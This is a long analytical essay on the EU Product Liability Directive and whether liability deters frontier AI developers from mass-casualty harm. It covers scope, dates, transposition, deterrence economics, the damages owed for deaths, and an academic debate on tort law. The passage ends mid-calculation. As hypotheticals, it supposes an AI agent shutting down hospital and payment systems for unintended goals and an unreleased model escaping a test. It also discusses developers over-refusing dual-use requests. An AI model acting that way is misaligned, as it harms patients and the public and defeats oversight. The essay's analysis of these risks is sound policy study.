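# Does EU product liability for software push frontier AI developers to prevent severe harm?

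## What does the EU directive make AI developers pay for, and from when?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires makers of defective products, including software and AI systems, to compensate people injured by them. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The EU's 27 member states must implement it through national laws, so victims sue under their own country's law. The directive sets most of what those laws must contain.

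The directive's drafters illustrated it with smart fridges, navigation systems and exploding glass bottles. The same rules would apply if a general-purpose AI model helped someone release a pathogen in a European city, or if an AI agent shut down hospital systems while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and many people died. What would the company that built the model owe the victims? Would the prospect of paying change what the company builds, years before any such event? No court has yet decided a case under the directive, so any answer is a prediction.

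Frontier developers are the few companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Severe harm here means mass casualties or the failure of essential services, not injuries to single users. The pathogen case is a misuse harm, which a person causes deliberately with the help of a model. The hospital case is a misalignment harm, which a model causes by pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. The difference matters in court because the developer can point to a criminal who caused a misuse harm, but usually has no such person to point to after a misalignment harm.

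### Liability without fault

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that somebody was careless. If a kettle's handle came off and the owner was scalded, she would have to prove that the manufacturer skipped a test or used a screw that no careful firm would have used, and the evidence for that is in the manufacturer's files. Under strict liability, she need only show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become a “Product”*, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), by an Austrian who builds his own apps, uses the kettle comparison to warn other small software makers that they now face the same liability as the kettle maker.

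The 1985 directive already made producers of physical goods liable without fault. Recital 2 of the new directive (the recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles) justifies this rule on the grounds that modern production carries risks even when everyone takes care, and that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share those risks fairly.

Strict liability does not cover all the harm a product causes. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts someone. Under Article 7, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 bases this expectation on the public at large, not on the particular victim's beliefs. The public has long had stable expectations about the safety of kettles, but hardly anyone could say how safe a model that can write software, plan and operate other programs should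 be. A court that has to decide this will probably look at what other developers managed to build. Its inquiry would then begin to resemble asking whether the developer was careless, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It eases this burden with presumptions, which are facts the court treats as proved unless the defendant disproves them. The developer also has defences, including that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

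### Who pays, and to whom

Article 4 lists software among products without qualification. Recital 13 adds that software counts however it is supplied, whether it runs on a laptop, runs in a distant data centre or comes as a subscription service. A model that customers reach only through a chat window or a programming interface is therefore a product. The same recital treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The German government reads the directive the same way. According to the Bundestag's summary of the German bill, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), product liability will extend to the makers of AI systems however they supply them.

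Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of e-books or media files, or bare source code. This limit matters more for language models than for most software. It excludes the contents of a chemistry textbook, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that gives a user the same contents. Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, a news report on the Austrian draft law, notes that a wrong chatbot answer is not enough on its own and that the product must have a legally relevant safety defect. A developer facing a misuse claim could argue that the harm came from information, and the victims could answer that the software generated, selected and adapted that information for the attacker. The directive's text gives some support to each side. The developer's argument is much weaker when an agent shuts down a hospital network, because the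 software then causes damage by running, which recital 13 gives as a reason for covering software.

Frontier models often reach users as a component of another company's product, such as a medical app or a customer service system. If the model causes a defect in that product, Article 8 holds both the model's developer and the product's manufacturer liable, and Article 12 lets victims claim full compensation from either. A developer outside the EU is still liable as a manufacturer, and so are its importer and its authorised representative in the EU, if it has them.

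Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons. Heirs can take over a dead person's claim, and so can an insurer that has already paid the victim. A company cannot claim for its own losses. Individuals can recover for death, personal injury and damage to private property or data, and the directive allows no cap on the total. Article 15 forbids contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability towards an injured person. A clause in a developer's terms of service that restricts damages to the past year's fees would therefore not limit what a user injured by a defect could recover, and most people who die in a mass-casualty event would never have accepted those terms. Businesses may still agree among themselves who finally bears the cost, so Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's alert for companies, recommends reviewing indemnity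 and recourse clauses.

### Which models it covers

The new rules apply to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026". In the version of November 2024, Article 2 said "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the old rules for products placed on the market before that day, so neither set of rules covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 7 May 2026, closed this gap by correcting the date in Article 2. Some summaries still use the old wording, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* and a law firm note from November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

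Placing on the market means the first commercial supply of a product in the EU, whether customers pay for it or not. This date decides which law applies, regardless of when the injury happens or, as Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out, when the victims sue. If an attacker in 2028 uses a model that its developer released in October 2026, the victims have to rely on the 1985 directive and would first have to convince a court that software is a product. According to Recital 3 of the new directive, the meaning of "product" under the old one had become uncertain.

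The rule is less clear for software. Recital 30 refers to a product that belongs to the same production series as another, so "product" seems to mean the individual item, such as a single kettle rather than a kettle model. A hosted AI model has no individual items. A court will have to decide whether a customer who first subscribes in 2027 to a model released in 2026 receives a new product or gains access to an old one. The more natural reading is that the relevant date is when the model version was first released.

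An old model can come under the new regime through a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, Article 4 counts a change as substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. Under Recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an old product within scope, but the directive's text is narrower. A routine security patch would not qualify, though an update that lets a chat model control the user's computer might. Because the change must be unforeseen, a developer that recorded it in its original risk assessment could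 keep the updated model under the old, weaker law.

Frontier developers replace their models quickly, so the number of old hosted models should shrink within a few years. But anyone who has downloaded a model that its developer published before December 2026 can keep using it indefinitely, and the 1985 rules will still apply to it.

Article 2 also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 defines this as openly shared code that users can freely access, use, modify and redistribute, and says that placing it on an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. The exemption ends where the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some frontier developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers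 set in training that make the model work. The recitals do not directly address whether such a release is commercial when the company earns money from related services. If the exemption does apply and another firm builds the model into its own commercial product, recital 15 makes that firm liable, not the original developer.

The directive could cover a model that its developer has not released, if the developer uses it in the Union. Under Article 4, a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. The directive applies once the company puts the product into service, which means first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. Internal use at an office in Dublin could meet that definition, but use or testing only in California would not. Article 11 also exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.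 If an unreleased model escaped from a test in the United States and damaged European hospitals, its developer would have a strong argument that the directive does not apply.

### Which states have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws. Few were early. In August 2026 Reed Smith sorted all 27 by progress:

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
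| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the Bundestag's vote for 8 October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the law was published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October. Reed Smith had expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn too. Other states were clearly going to be late. Austria closed the consultation on its draft on 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent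 a bill to parliament. On the same day, Matheson wrote that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. Ireland is a small state, but many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

A person injured in a member state that has not implemented the directive on time cannot enforce it directly against an AI developer. Article 24 addresses the directive to the member states, and under settled EU case law an unimplemented directive creates no obligations for private parties. In the leading case, *Faccini Dori* (1994), an Italian consumer wanted to cancel a language course. An EU directive gave her that right, but the Court of Justice held that she could not invoke it against the seller because Italy had not implemented it. A victim in Austria would be in the same position. She could ask the court to interpret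 the existing Austrian act in line with the new directive as far as its wording permits, which may not be far if the act was written only for physical goods. She could also seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, but taxpayers would then bear a loss that the directive meant for the manufacturer. Once Austria legislates, its transitional clause will decide what happens to products released in the meantime.

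The delay probably affects developers less than victims. A frontier developer normally sells the same model across the whole Union, and German law alone exposes it to claims in the largest member state. While the delay lasts, it reduces the amount developers can expect to pay in claims but does not eliminate it. The European Union has marked the directive as relevant to the European Economic Area, so Jones Day expects it to extend to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

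### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, alongside its revision of product liability law, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. Both companies and individuals could have relied on it. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, recounts that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider reconsideration of over-regulation that followed the United States' turn to deregulation. The EU's AI Act stayed in place, but it imposes safety duties in advance and gives victims no right to damages.

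The product liability directive thus became the main uniform liability rule for AI across the EU. Article 2 leaves national law on fault and contract untouched, and claimants can use both the directive and national law, but national rules of proof differ from country to country. Italy has filled part of the gap. Its Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, gives people harmed by AI systems disclosure of evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In a member state without such rules, a hospital company that loses millions because an AI agent disabled its systems has to prove the developer's fault or a breach of contract in the ordinary way.

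## How is liability supposed to make products safer, and does it?

Liability compensates victims, but it may also prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid causing them. The economist Steven Shavell formalized this argument in the 1980s, and it is still the standard account of how liability deters harm.

### Why a maker who pays takes more care

In an example with invented figures, a manufacturer's kettles cause 1 million euros of harm from burns each year, and its engineers can offer three improvements.

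| Improvement | Cost per year (euros) | Burns prevented per year (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger handle screws | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Automatic cut-off | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Double wall | 150,000 | 100,000 |

If the maker never pays for burns and buyers cannot tell a safe kettle from a dangerous one, the maker has no financial reason to make these changes. If it pays for every burn, it will fit the screws and the cut-off, because each costs less than the damages it saves. It will leave out the double wall, which would cost 150,000 euros and save only 100,000 in damages. The maker then spends 300,000 euros on safety and pays 200,000 for the remaining burns, a total of 500,000, compared with 550,000 if it added the double wall.

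A liable maker chooses the safety spending x that minimises x + p(x) × H, where H is the loss from an accident and p(x) is the chance of one, which falls as x rises. It keeps spending until the next euro would save less than a euro of expected damages. Because the maker pays for the victims' losses, its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for the maker and victims together.

This works only if the compensation a maker expects to pay matches the harm. A maker that expected to pay for a quarter of the burns would save 125,000 euros in compensation by fitting the screws and only 75,000 by adding the cut-off. It would fit the screws but not the cut-off, and burns costing 500,000 euros a year would continue.

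Strict liability also affects how much a company sells. A careful maker still has to pay for the burns its precautions don't prevent, so it adds that cost to the price and people buy fewer kettles. Under negligence law a careful maker owes nothing, so the victims bear those losses and the kettle's price doesn't reflect them. For an AI developer, the equivalent of selling fewer kettles might be releasing a model later or offering its most dangerous capabilities to fewer customers.

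### Buyers and strangers

Even without liability, a kettle maker has a reason to make its product safe, because buyers who know which kettles burn people will avoid them. If buyers were perfectly informed, this pressure would be enough to make the maker fit the screws and the cut-off. The economic case for liability towards customers therefore depends on how much customers don't know about the risks. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell used this reasoning in "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability", a sceptical article in the Harvard Law Review. They argued that for many widely sold products, customers and safety regulators already put so much pressure on makers that liability adds little, while lawsuits cost a great deal.

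Their objection is much weaker when a product harms strangers. Someone who dies in an epidemic that an attacker started with a model's help need not have been a customer of the developer. Economists call such a loss a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The model's price won't reflect that cost unless the law or public anger makes the developer bear it.

Customers may even push the developer to weaken its safeguards against misuse. An attacker wants a model that answers, and an honest biologist whose legitimate questions the model refuses may move to a less cautious competitor. The market does more to prevent harm from misalignment. A hospital does not want an agent that shuts down its systems, so it will look for a reliable one, which also benefits its patients. But the hospital does not bear the full cost of its patients' deaths, and it may know as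 little as they do about how the agent would behave in a rare situation.

### What a developer should expect to pay

The kettle maker that paid for every burn had a simple calculation to make. A frontier developer's bill for severe harm could fall short of the harm for several reasons. The law may not compensate the whole loss, the victims may fail to prove their case, payment may come years later, and the developer may not have enough money. A formula for its expected liability under the directive combines these:

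**Expected liability = p × q × d × min(rH, A)**

- p is the chance that the harm happens.
- q is the chance that the victims' claims succeed.
- d is the discount for delay, since a payment due in several years costs less today.
- H is the total loss.
- r is the share of the loss that the directive compensates.
- A is the value of the developer's assets that victims can reach.

The expression min(rH, A) means the smaller of the two amounts: the developer pays what it owes or what it has.

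As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 10 billion euros, r is 0.2, q is 0.25 and d is 0.8, and the developer has enough assets to pay any damages. If the victims won, it would owe 2 billion euros. Multiplying by their chance of winning gives 500 million, and discounting for delay reduces this to 400 million. Because the harm has only a 1% chance of happening, the developer's expected liability is 4 million euros, which is 4% of the expected loss of 100 million.

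This changes which precautions are worth buying. A safeguard that cost 20 million euros and halved the risk would prevent 50 million euros of expected loss but cut the developer's expected liability by only 2 million. A developer whose only reason to reduce the risk was this liability would not buy it, but would buy any equally effective safeguard that cost less than 2 million. Even a small expected liability can therefore justify cheap precautions.

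The 4% is the product of r, q and d, so it doesn't depend on how likely or large the harm is, as long as the developer can pay. If victims could reach only 1 billion euros of the developer's assets, the expected bill would fall to 2 million euros, and a larger catastrophe would not raise it.

The formula leaves out other costs a developer would worry about, such as legal fees, lost customers and companies' claims under national law. It also treats p as known, but a developer acts on its own estimate. A developer that put the risk at 0.1% would calculate an expected bill of 400,000 euros.

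The following sections examine r, q, d and A in turn.

### Did liability make other products safer?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, finds no evidence that product liability has raised spending on safety. Bertolini, a professor of private law, instead credits product safety legislation and companies' concern for their reputation. His evidence does not fully support his conclusion, but if he is right, the directive would need to work much better for AI than its predecessor did for ordinary goods.

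Bertolini's argument rests partly on the article by Polinsky and Shavell, whose doubts about product liability apply best to widely sold products that customers and regulators already understand. It also rests on the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within a short time, and investigators traced the crashes to a design defect in the flight control system. Boeing's share price fell as soon as the news spread, long before any court could penalise the company. Bertolini infers that a rational company will adopt the highest available safety standards whether or not it fears lawsuits. But Boeing had the same reputation to lose when it designed the aircraft, and that did not prevent the defect. Nor can the fall in its share price be attributed to reputation alone, since investors were presumably also estimating what Boeing would have to pay in compensation.

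A company's reputation suffers only if the public learns which product caused the harm, as Bertolini acknowledges in a footnote. Even in a catastrophe, shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so the fear of losing customers stops growing at about the same point as the fear of damages.

Bertolini's main statistical evidence comes from small private aircraft in the United States. He reports that the industry won an exemption from all product liability rules and that the number of accidents was unchanged 20 years later. He concludes from this that liability had not been making the aircraft safer. His account differs from the study he cites, by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok.

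Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) explains that the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted manufacturers only from claims over aircraft at least 18 years old. The paper uses this age limit to estimate the effect of ending a manufacturer's liability, and finds that aircraft became less likely to be in an accident. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes the economists' estimate of the fall, about 13.6%, and their explanation that it was largely due to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

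The explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. Once owners and pilots, or their families, could no longer sue the manufacturer, they had more reason to be careful. Accidents became less likely after the exemption, rather than staying the same as in Bertolini's account of the study. This difference does not help the case for liability.

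The study provides little evidence, however, on whether liability makes manufacturers build safer products, because the exempt aircraft were at least 18 years old and manufacturers could no longer redesign them. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's own blog, Marginal Revolution, notes that when the law moves liability from producers to consumers, both usually change their behavior. With old aircraft, only the owners and pilots could do so.

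Moral hazard should matter less for severe harm from AI. Strangers who die in an epidemic that a model helped cause could not have protected themselves by using the model more carefully. A hospital company that deploys an agent cannot claim its own losses under the directive, so it still has a strong reason to supervise the agent. Moral hazard is more likely among consumers, who might check an AI system's work less closely if they expected its developer to compensate them.

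Bertolini also compares Europe with the United States. The liability rules are similar, and American law inspired the 1985 directive, but Americans bring vastly more claims. He reasons that product safety can hardly differ as much as the number of claims does, and concludes that litigation and safety are unrelated. He overlooks that many manufacturers sell the same design on both continents. If American lawsuits made a car safer, European drivers would benefit without suing, and the comparison would show no difference. The same applies to frontier models, which developers typically sell worldwide. European liability would add to whatever pressure American courts already exert on the same model.

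### What liability does to innovation

Research suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that among American manufacturers, moderate liability costs went together with more product research, and very high costs with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants, whose makers buy special plastics from outside suppliers. After lawsuits over failed implants greatly increased those suppliers' liability risk, patenting of new implants fell relative to other medical devices. The suppliers could reduce their risk by no longer selling plastics for implants, without making the plastics safer.

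Similarly, annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits multiplied over planes built decades earlier. Other causes may have contributed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines reached the market after the law shielded manufacturers from liability.

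These cases suggest that liability does influence companies, but that withdrawing a product can be easier than improving it. Withdrawing a vaccine or implant harms patients, but if a model can help design a pathogen, withdrawing that capability might be what the public needs, provided that the developer keeps the useful research tools that resemble it.

American results probably overstate what the same rules would do in Europe. Bertolini attributes the difference in litigation between the US and Europe to higher American damages, lawyers who work for a share of the award, and class actions that spread the cost of a case among many victims. These raise both the chance of a successful claim and the amount the company then pays. A rule that had a modest effect on American manufacturers could therefore have a smaller one on companies that expect European claims. This evidence is also hard to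 extend to severe harm from AI, because researchers can count aircraft accidents before and after a law changes but cannot observe the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Bertolini adds a theoretical argument that fault liability deters better than strict liability. The invented 1% risk shows how this could be true. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 million euros and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the developer must still pay if the harm occurs, so the safeguard cuts its expected bill from 4 million to 2 million euros. That saves less than the safeguard costs, so the developer would not buy it. Under a fault rule, a developer that installed the safeguard a court expected would owe nothing, so it would save the full 4 million and buy the safeguard.

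This advantage depends on courts knowing which safeguard to expect, and it shrinks if victims find fault harder to prove than a defect. The directive may preserve some of the advantage if courts judge a model against other developers' safeguards. Bertolini still recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems because he considers it the better way to compensate victims.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

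Experts disagree about whether liability or advance regulation should be the main way to make frontier AI safer. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that liability should supplement regulation. Tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongful harm, already applied to American developers when Congress had passed almost no rules for frontier models, so they see it as a way to fill the gap. They expect it to remain useful after regulation arrives, because courts can judge new technology case by case and companies should find many courts harder to influence than a single agency.

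If they had to choose, however, they would choose regulation. Victims may be unable to connect their injury to a particular model, or may never learn that a model was involved. A case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they find it unfair, and no company can pay more than it has. The three also suspect that the developers most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger. Because their estimate of p would be too low, these developers would expect to pay little in damages, and liability would restrain them least.

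The American law professor Gabriel Weil replied within three months in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the externality that developers create risks for other people and do not bear the cost. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects the reverse with AI, where regulators cannot estimate how much risk a particular decision in a laboratory adds, but investigators have a better chance of tracing harm from a model to its developer. Liability therefore makes the developer pay for the harm without requiring a regulator to estimate the risk beforehand.

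Weil's strongest argument is that developers understand their models better than any agency does, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A regulator can require established precautions but cannot list those that no one has invented. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, because they must pay for harm even if they followed every accepted practice. Negligence law gives them much less reason to go beyond those practices. This lack of knowledge is also a problem for Bertolini's preference for safety legislation. Aviation authorities can write detailed rules because they know a great deal about what makes an aircraft safe.

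Ramakrishnan, one of the three whom Weil answered, argues in his later article that liability may stop developers from learning about their models' risks. Testing a model for dangerous abilities produces records that victims could use against the company. For most products, outsiders could do the research instead, but a handful of companies hold much of the expertise on frontier AI. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan suggested in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, but by 2026 he had concluded that the law urgently needed to give officials or independent experts the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

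The directive only partly addresses his concern. Its development risk defence depends on the most advanced knowledge of the time, so a developer could not escape liability by ignoring what other researchers had found. But if the leading developers all avoided a question, that knowledge might not include an answer, and the defence could then protect them. The incentive Weil describes to search for new precautions would be weakest for dangers that nobody had studied.

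Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether subsidies can keep strict liability from discouraging useful activities. Suppose a user asks a model for code that could help either an attacker or a security engineer. Under strict liability, the developer pays if an attacker misuses the code but receives little of the benefit if an engineer uses it to protect a hospital. The developer will therefore tend to refuse such requests too often. Weil proposes public subsidies for benefits that developers don't capture, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about this request. He argues that only a subsidy for providing that capability in those circumstances would, and he doubts that any legislature will design one.

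Weil and his opponents disagree less about catastrophes than the titles of their papers suggest. Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm larger than the developer could pay for. He would add compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, while his opponents would rely on regulation. He also concedes that liability cannot address every danger a developer creates for the public. For example, he sees no plausible way to hold a company liable if its release pushed a rival to hurry and the rival's model then caused a disaster.

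Both sides argue mainly from American law, and Van der Merwe and colleagues say that only some of their points may carry over to countries such as Germany and France. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil identifies the need to prove negligence as a major weakness of existing American law, but the directive removes that requirement for the injuries it covers. The directive also sets the rule before the first case, which answers part of the complaint that courts develop the law too slowly. Weil wants legislatures to act early because companies respond to the liability they expect.

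Some European scholars had proposed liability as the key mechanism before this American exchange. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), by Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, criticised the draft AI Act for trying to work backwards from every possible harm to a rule that would prevent it. It proposed dividing liability between a system's developers and deployers according to where the source of harm lay. A developer would then need to know what data had gone into its model and how to retrain it after a breach of the law. The paper was written before the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

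## How much of a mass-casualty loss would the developer owe?

Even if a court held a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe in Europe, the directive would make it pay for only a small share of the loss. That share is r in the formula for expected liability, and it was 0.2 in the earlier invented example. If courts award what they usually award today, r is about 0.07 for an attack that kills many people and about 0.002 for an agent that shuts down essential services.

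Those estimates come from two hypothetical cases. In the attack scenario, attackers helped by a commercially sold model kill 1,000 EU residents, injure 5,000 and cause 10 billion euros of business and public losses. In the agent scenario, a commercially sold AI agent, acting in a way nobody intended, shuts down hospital and payment systems. As a result, 40 people die and businesses lose 10 billion euros. Both estimates apply only if the victims win, which is far from certain.

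### Which losses count

Article 6 of the European Union's directive lets individuals claim for psychological harm, but recital 21 limits this to medically certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. A survivor of the attack diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder would qualify, but someone who was afraid to take the train for a month would not.

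The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A freelance translator who keeps client files and family photos on one laptop could claim for the ruined laptop and the photos, but not for the client files. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill with its official reasons, it makes no difference what she was using the laptop for when the damage happened. She could claim the cost of restoring the photos even if she never restored them. If nobody could restore them, she would be compensated only for their economic value, and family photos rarely have any.

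Under Article 6, a person who suffers an injury or damage that the directive covers can claim compensation for all the material losses that result from it. Suppose two self-employed bakers live in the city that the attackers strike. One catches the disease and cannot work for six months, so she can claim her lost income. The other stays healthy but has to close for six months because the authorities have sealed off his street. He loses just as much income but cannot claim it under the directive, because it is a pure economic loss, meaning one that does not follow from injury or from damage to property or data.

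The directive lets only individuals claim for their own losses, so it also excludes most of what a catastrophe costs businesses and governments, such as an airline's losses from empty planes or a city's bill for decontaminating its underground railway.

### What courts award for a death

The EU directive sets no amount of compensation for a death. Recital 23 requires full compensation for material losses but leaves the calculation to the member states, and it requires compensation for pain, grief and other non-material losses only where national law provides for it. Under recital 27, national law also determines whether relatives can claim for what they suffer because of the victim's death.

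German law allows three main claims after a death. Whoever has to bear the funeral costs can recover them. People whom the victim was legally obliged to support, including a spouse but not an unmarried partner, can claim the maintenance they have lost. Since 2017, close relatives can also claim bereavement money. The product liability bill applied these general rules to defective products, and that provision is now law because the Bundestag, as A&O Shearman reports, changed only the section on disclosing evidence.

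Bereavement awards in Germany are modest. When legislators introduced them, they expected about 10,000 euros per person. According to the GDV, the German insurers' association, the Federal Court of Justice treats this figure as a rough guide from which judges may depart in either direction, and lower courts now award between 10,000 and 15,000 euros. The GDV also mentions a claimant who was asking the federal court for 30,000. A paper for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, an annual conference on traffic law, argues that inflation should lift the guide figure above 12,000 euros and that the award should depend partly on how seriously the defendant was at fault. If courts take fault into account, a developer that is liable without fault might pay less than a careless one.

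German lawyers disagree about whether relatives who become ill with grief can receive both bereavement money and compensation for psychological injury. A working group at the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag concluded that they cannot, because bereavement money merges into the relative's own claim for psychological injury. OLG Nürnberg (2026), an appeal court, took the view that the two claims supplement each other, but it did not extend the claim for psychological injury to a close childhood friend.

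Other states compensate grief very differently. French judges often consult a guide compiled by the judge Benoît Mornet, which suggests roughly 20,000 to 30,000 euros for the loss of a spouse, parent or child. Italian courts commonly use tables from Milan, whose 2024 edition allows up to about 391,000 euros for each such loss.

Compensation for lost maintenance can exceed compensation for grief. If a 40-year-old victim contributed 1,500 euros a month to a spouse and two children and would have continued for 20 years, the lost maintenance totals 360,000 euros, or about 300,000 as a single payment today at an interest rate of 2%. The next table assumes that this victim also leaves a parent, that the funeral costs 10,000 euros and that maintenance is the same in each country. It uses grief awards per relative of 12,000 euros in Germany, 25,000 in France and 250,000 in Italy.

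| Award for one death (euros) | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief of four relatives | 48,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lost maintenance | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Funeral | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 358,000 | 410,000 | 1,310,000 |

The developer would owe only about 34,000 euros for the death of a German pensioner with two adult children and no dependants, not counting any medical bills or any claim the children inherit for the victim's own suffering.

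Governments use a much higher figure when they decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. The European Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport puts the value of a statistical life at 3.6 million euros, in 2016 prices. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay 36 euros to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would pay 3.6 million euros in total to prevent one expected death. The German family's award is 10% of that value, the French family's 11% and the Italian family's 36%.

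The award is lower because it compensates survivors for some of their losses, whereas the statistical value, which is used to decide how much to spend on prevention, also includes what the victim's own life was worth to them. German law does not compensate that loss after death. The higher figure is the relevant one for deterrence. A developer that expects to pay 358,000 euros for a death has no financial reason to spend a million euros on preventing it, although a transport ministry would consider that spending worthwhile.

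### Health insurers and the end of the ceiling

Most Europeans do not pay their own hospital bills, so a victim who survives the attack may have few medical costs to claim. The developer would still owe those costs, because an insurer that has paid them can take over the victim's claim (subrogation). In Germany the claim passes automatically to a public health insurer that owes the victim treatment, and to a pension insurer that pays a widow's pension. An employer that continues to pay an injured worker's wages also acquires the worker's claim for that money. Taking over a victim's claim is one of the few ways a company can recover anything under the directive.

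Subrogation keeps the losses that insurers have already paid in the calculation of what the developer owes, without increasing the total loss. It also creates claimants with legal departments and thousands of similar files. Its effect will vary between countries, because national law decides whether the claim passes to whoever compensated the victim. Danish law, for example, generally bars public bodies from recovering social benefits from the person who caused the injury.

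Removing liability caps matters more for a catastrophe. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Germany set its cap at 85 million euros and Spain at about 63 million. The new directive allows no such cap, so the German bill dropped Germany's.

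The liability ceiling made no difference for a single exploding bottle, but it would have in the attack scenario. If the old German law had covered all the victims, the developer would have owed at most 85 million euros for 1,000 deaths and 5,000 injuries, or about 14,000 euros per victim. Under the new law, each additional death increases what the developer would pay, at least until it runs out of money.

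### Victims outside the EU

If an epidemic spread beyond the Union, the directive would largely not apply to the harm outside it. When a case involves several countries, courts in most member states choose the applicable law under the Rome II Regulation. Under Article 5, they apply the law of the country where the victim habitually lived when the damage occurred, provided that the product was marketed there. Failing that, they apply the law of the country where the product was acquired, and then that of the country where the damage occurred, in each case only if the product was marketed there. A developer that could not reasonably have foreseen marketing in the chosen country can rely on the law of its own country instead. Courts may also apply another country's law if the case is clearly much more closely connected with that country.

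So if an attack in Rome killed an American tourist, and the developer sold the model in the United States, American law would normally govern the family's claim, even in an Italian court. If the attack started an epidemic that reached Mumbai, Indian law would normally govern the claims of Indians infected there. France, Spain, the Netherlands and several other states apply an older Hague convention on product liability instead of Article 5, but it would usually lead to the same law for someone injured at home.

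Foreign victims may still win damages under their own law, and American awards can far exceed European ones. But the directive doesn't increase what the developer owes these victims.

### The attack scenario

To calculate r, each loss needs two values: what it costs society and what the directive would make the developer pay.

The Commission's handbook puts society's loss at 3.6 million euros for a death, about 500,000 for a serious injury and 40,000 for a slight one. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 injuries are serious.

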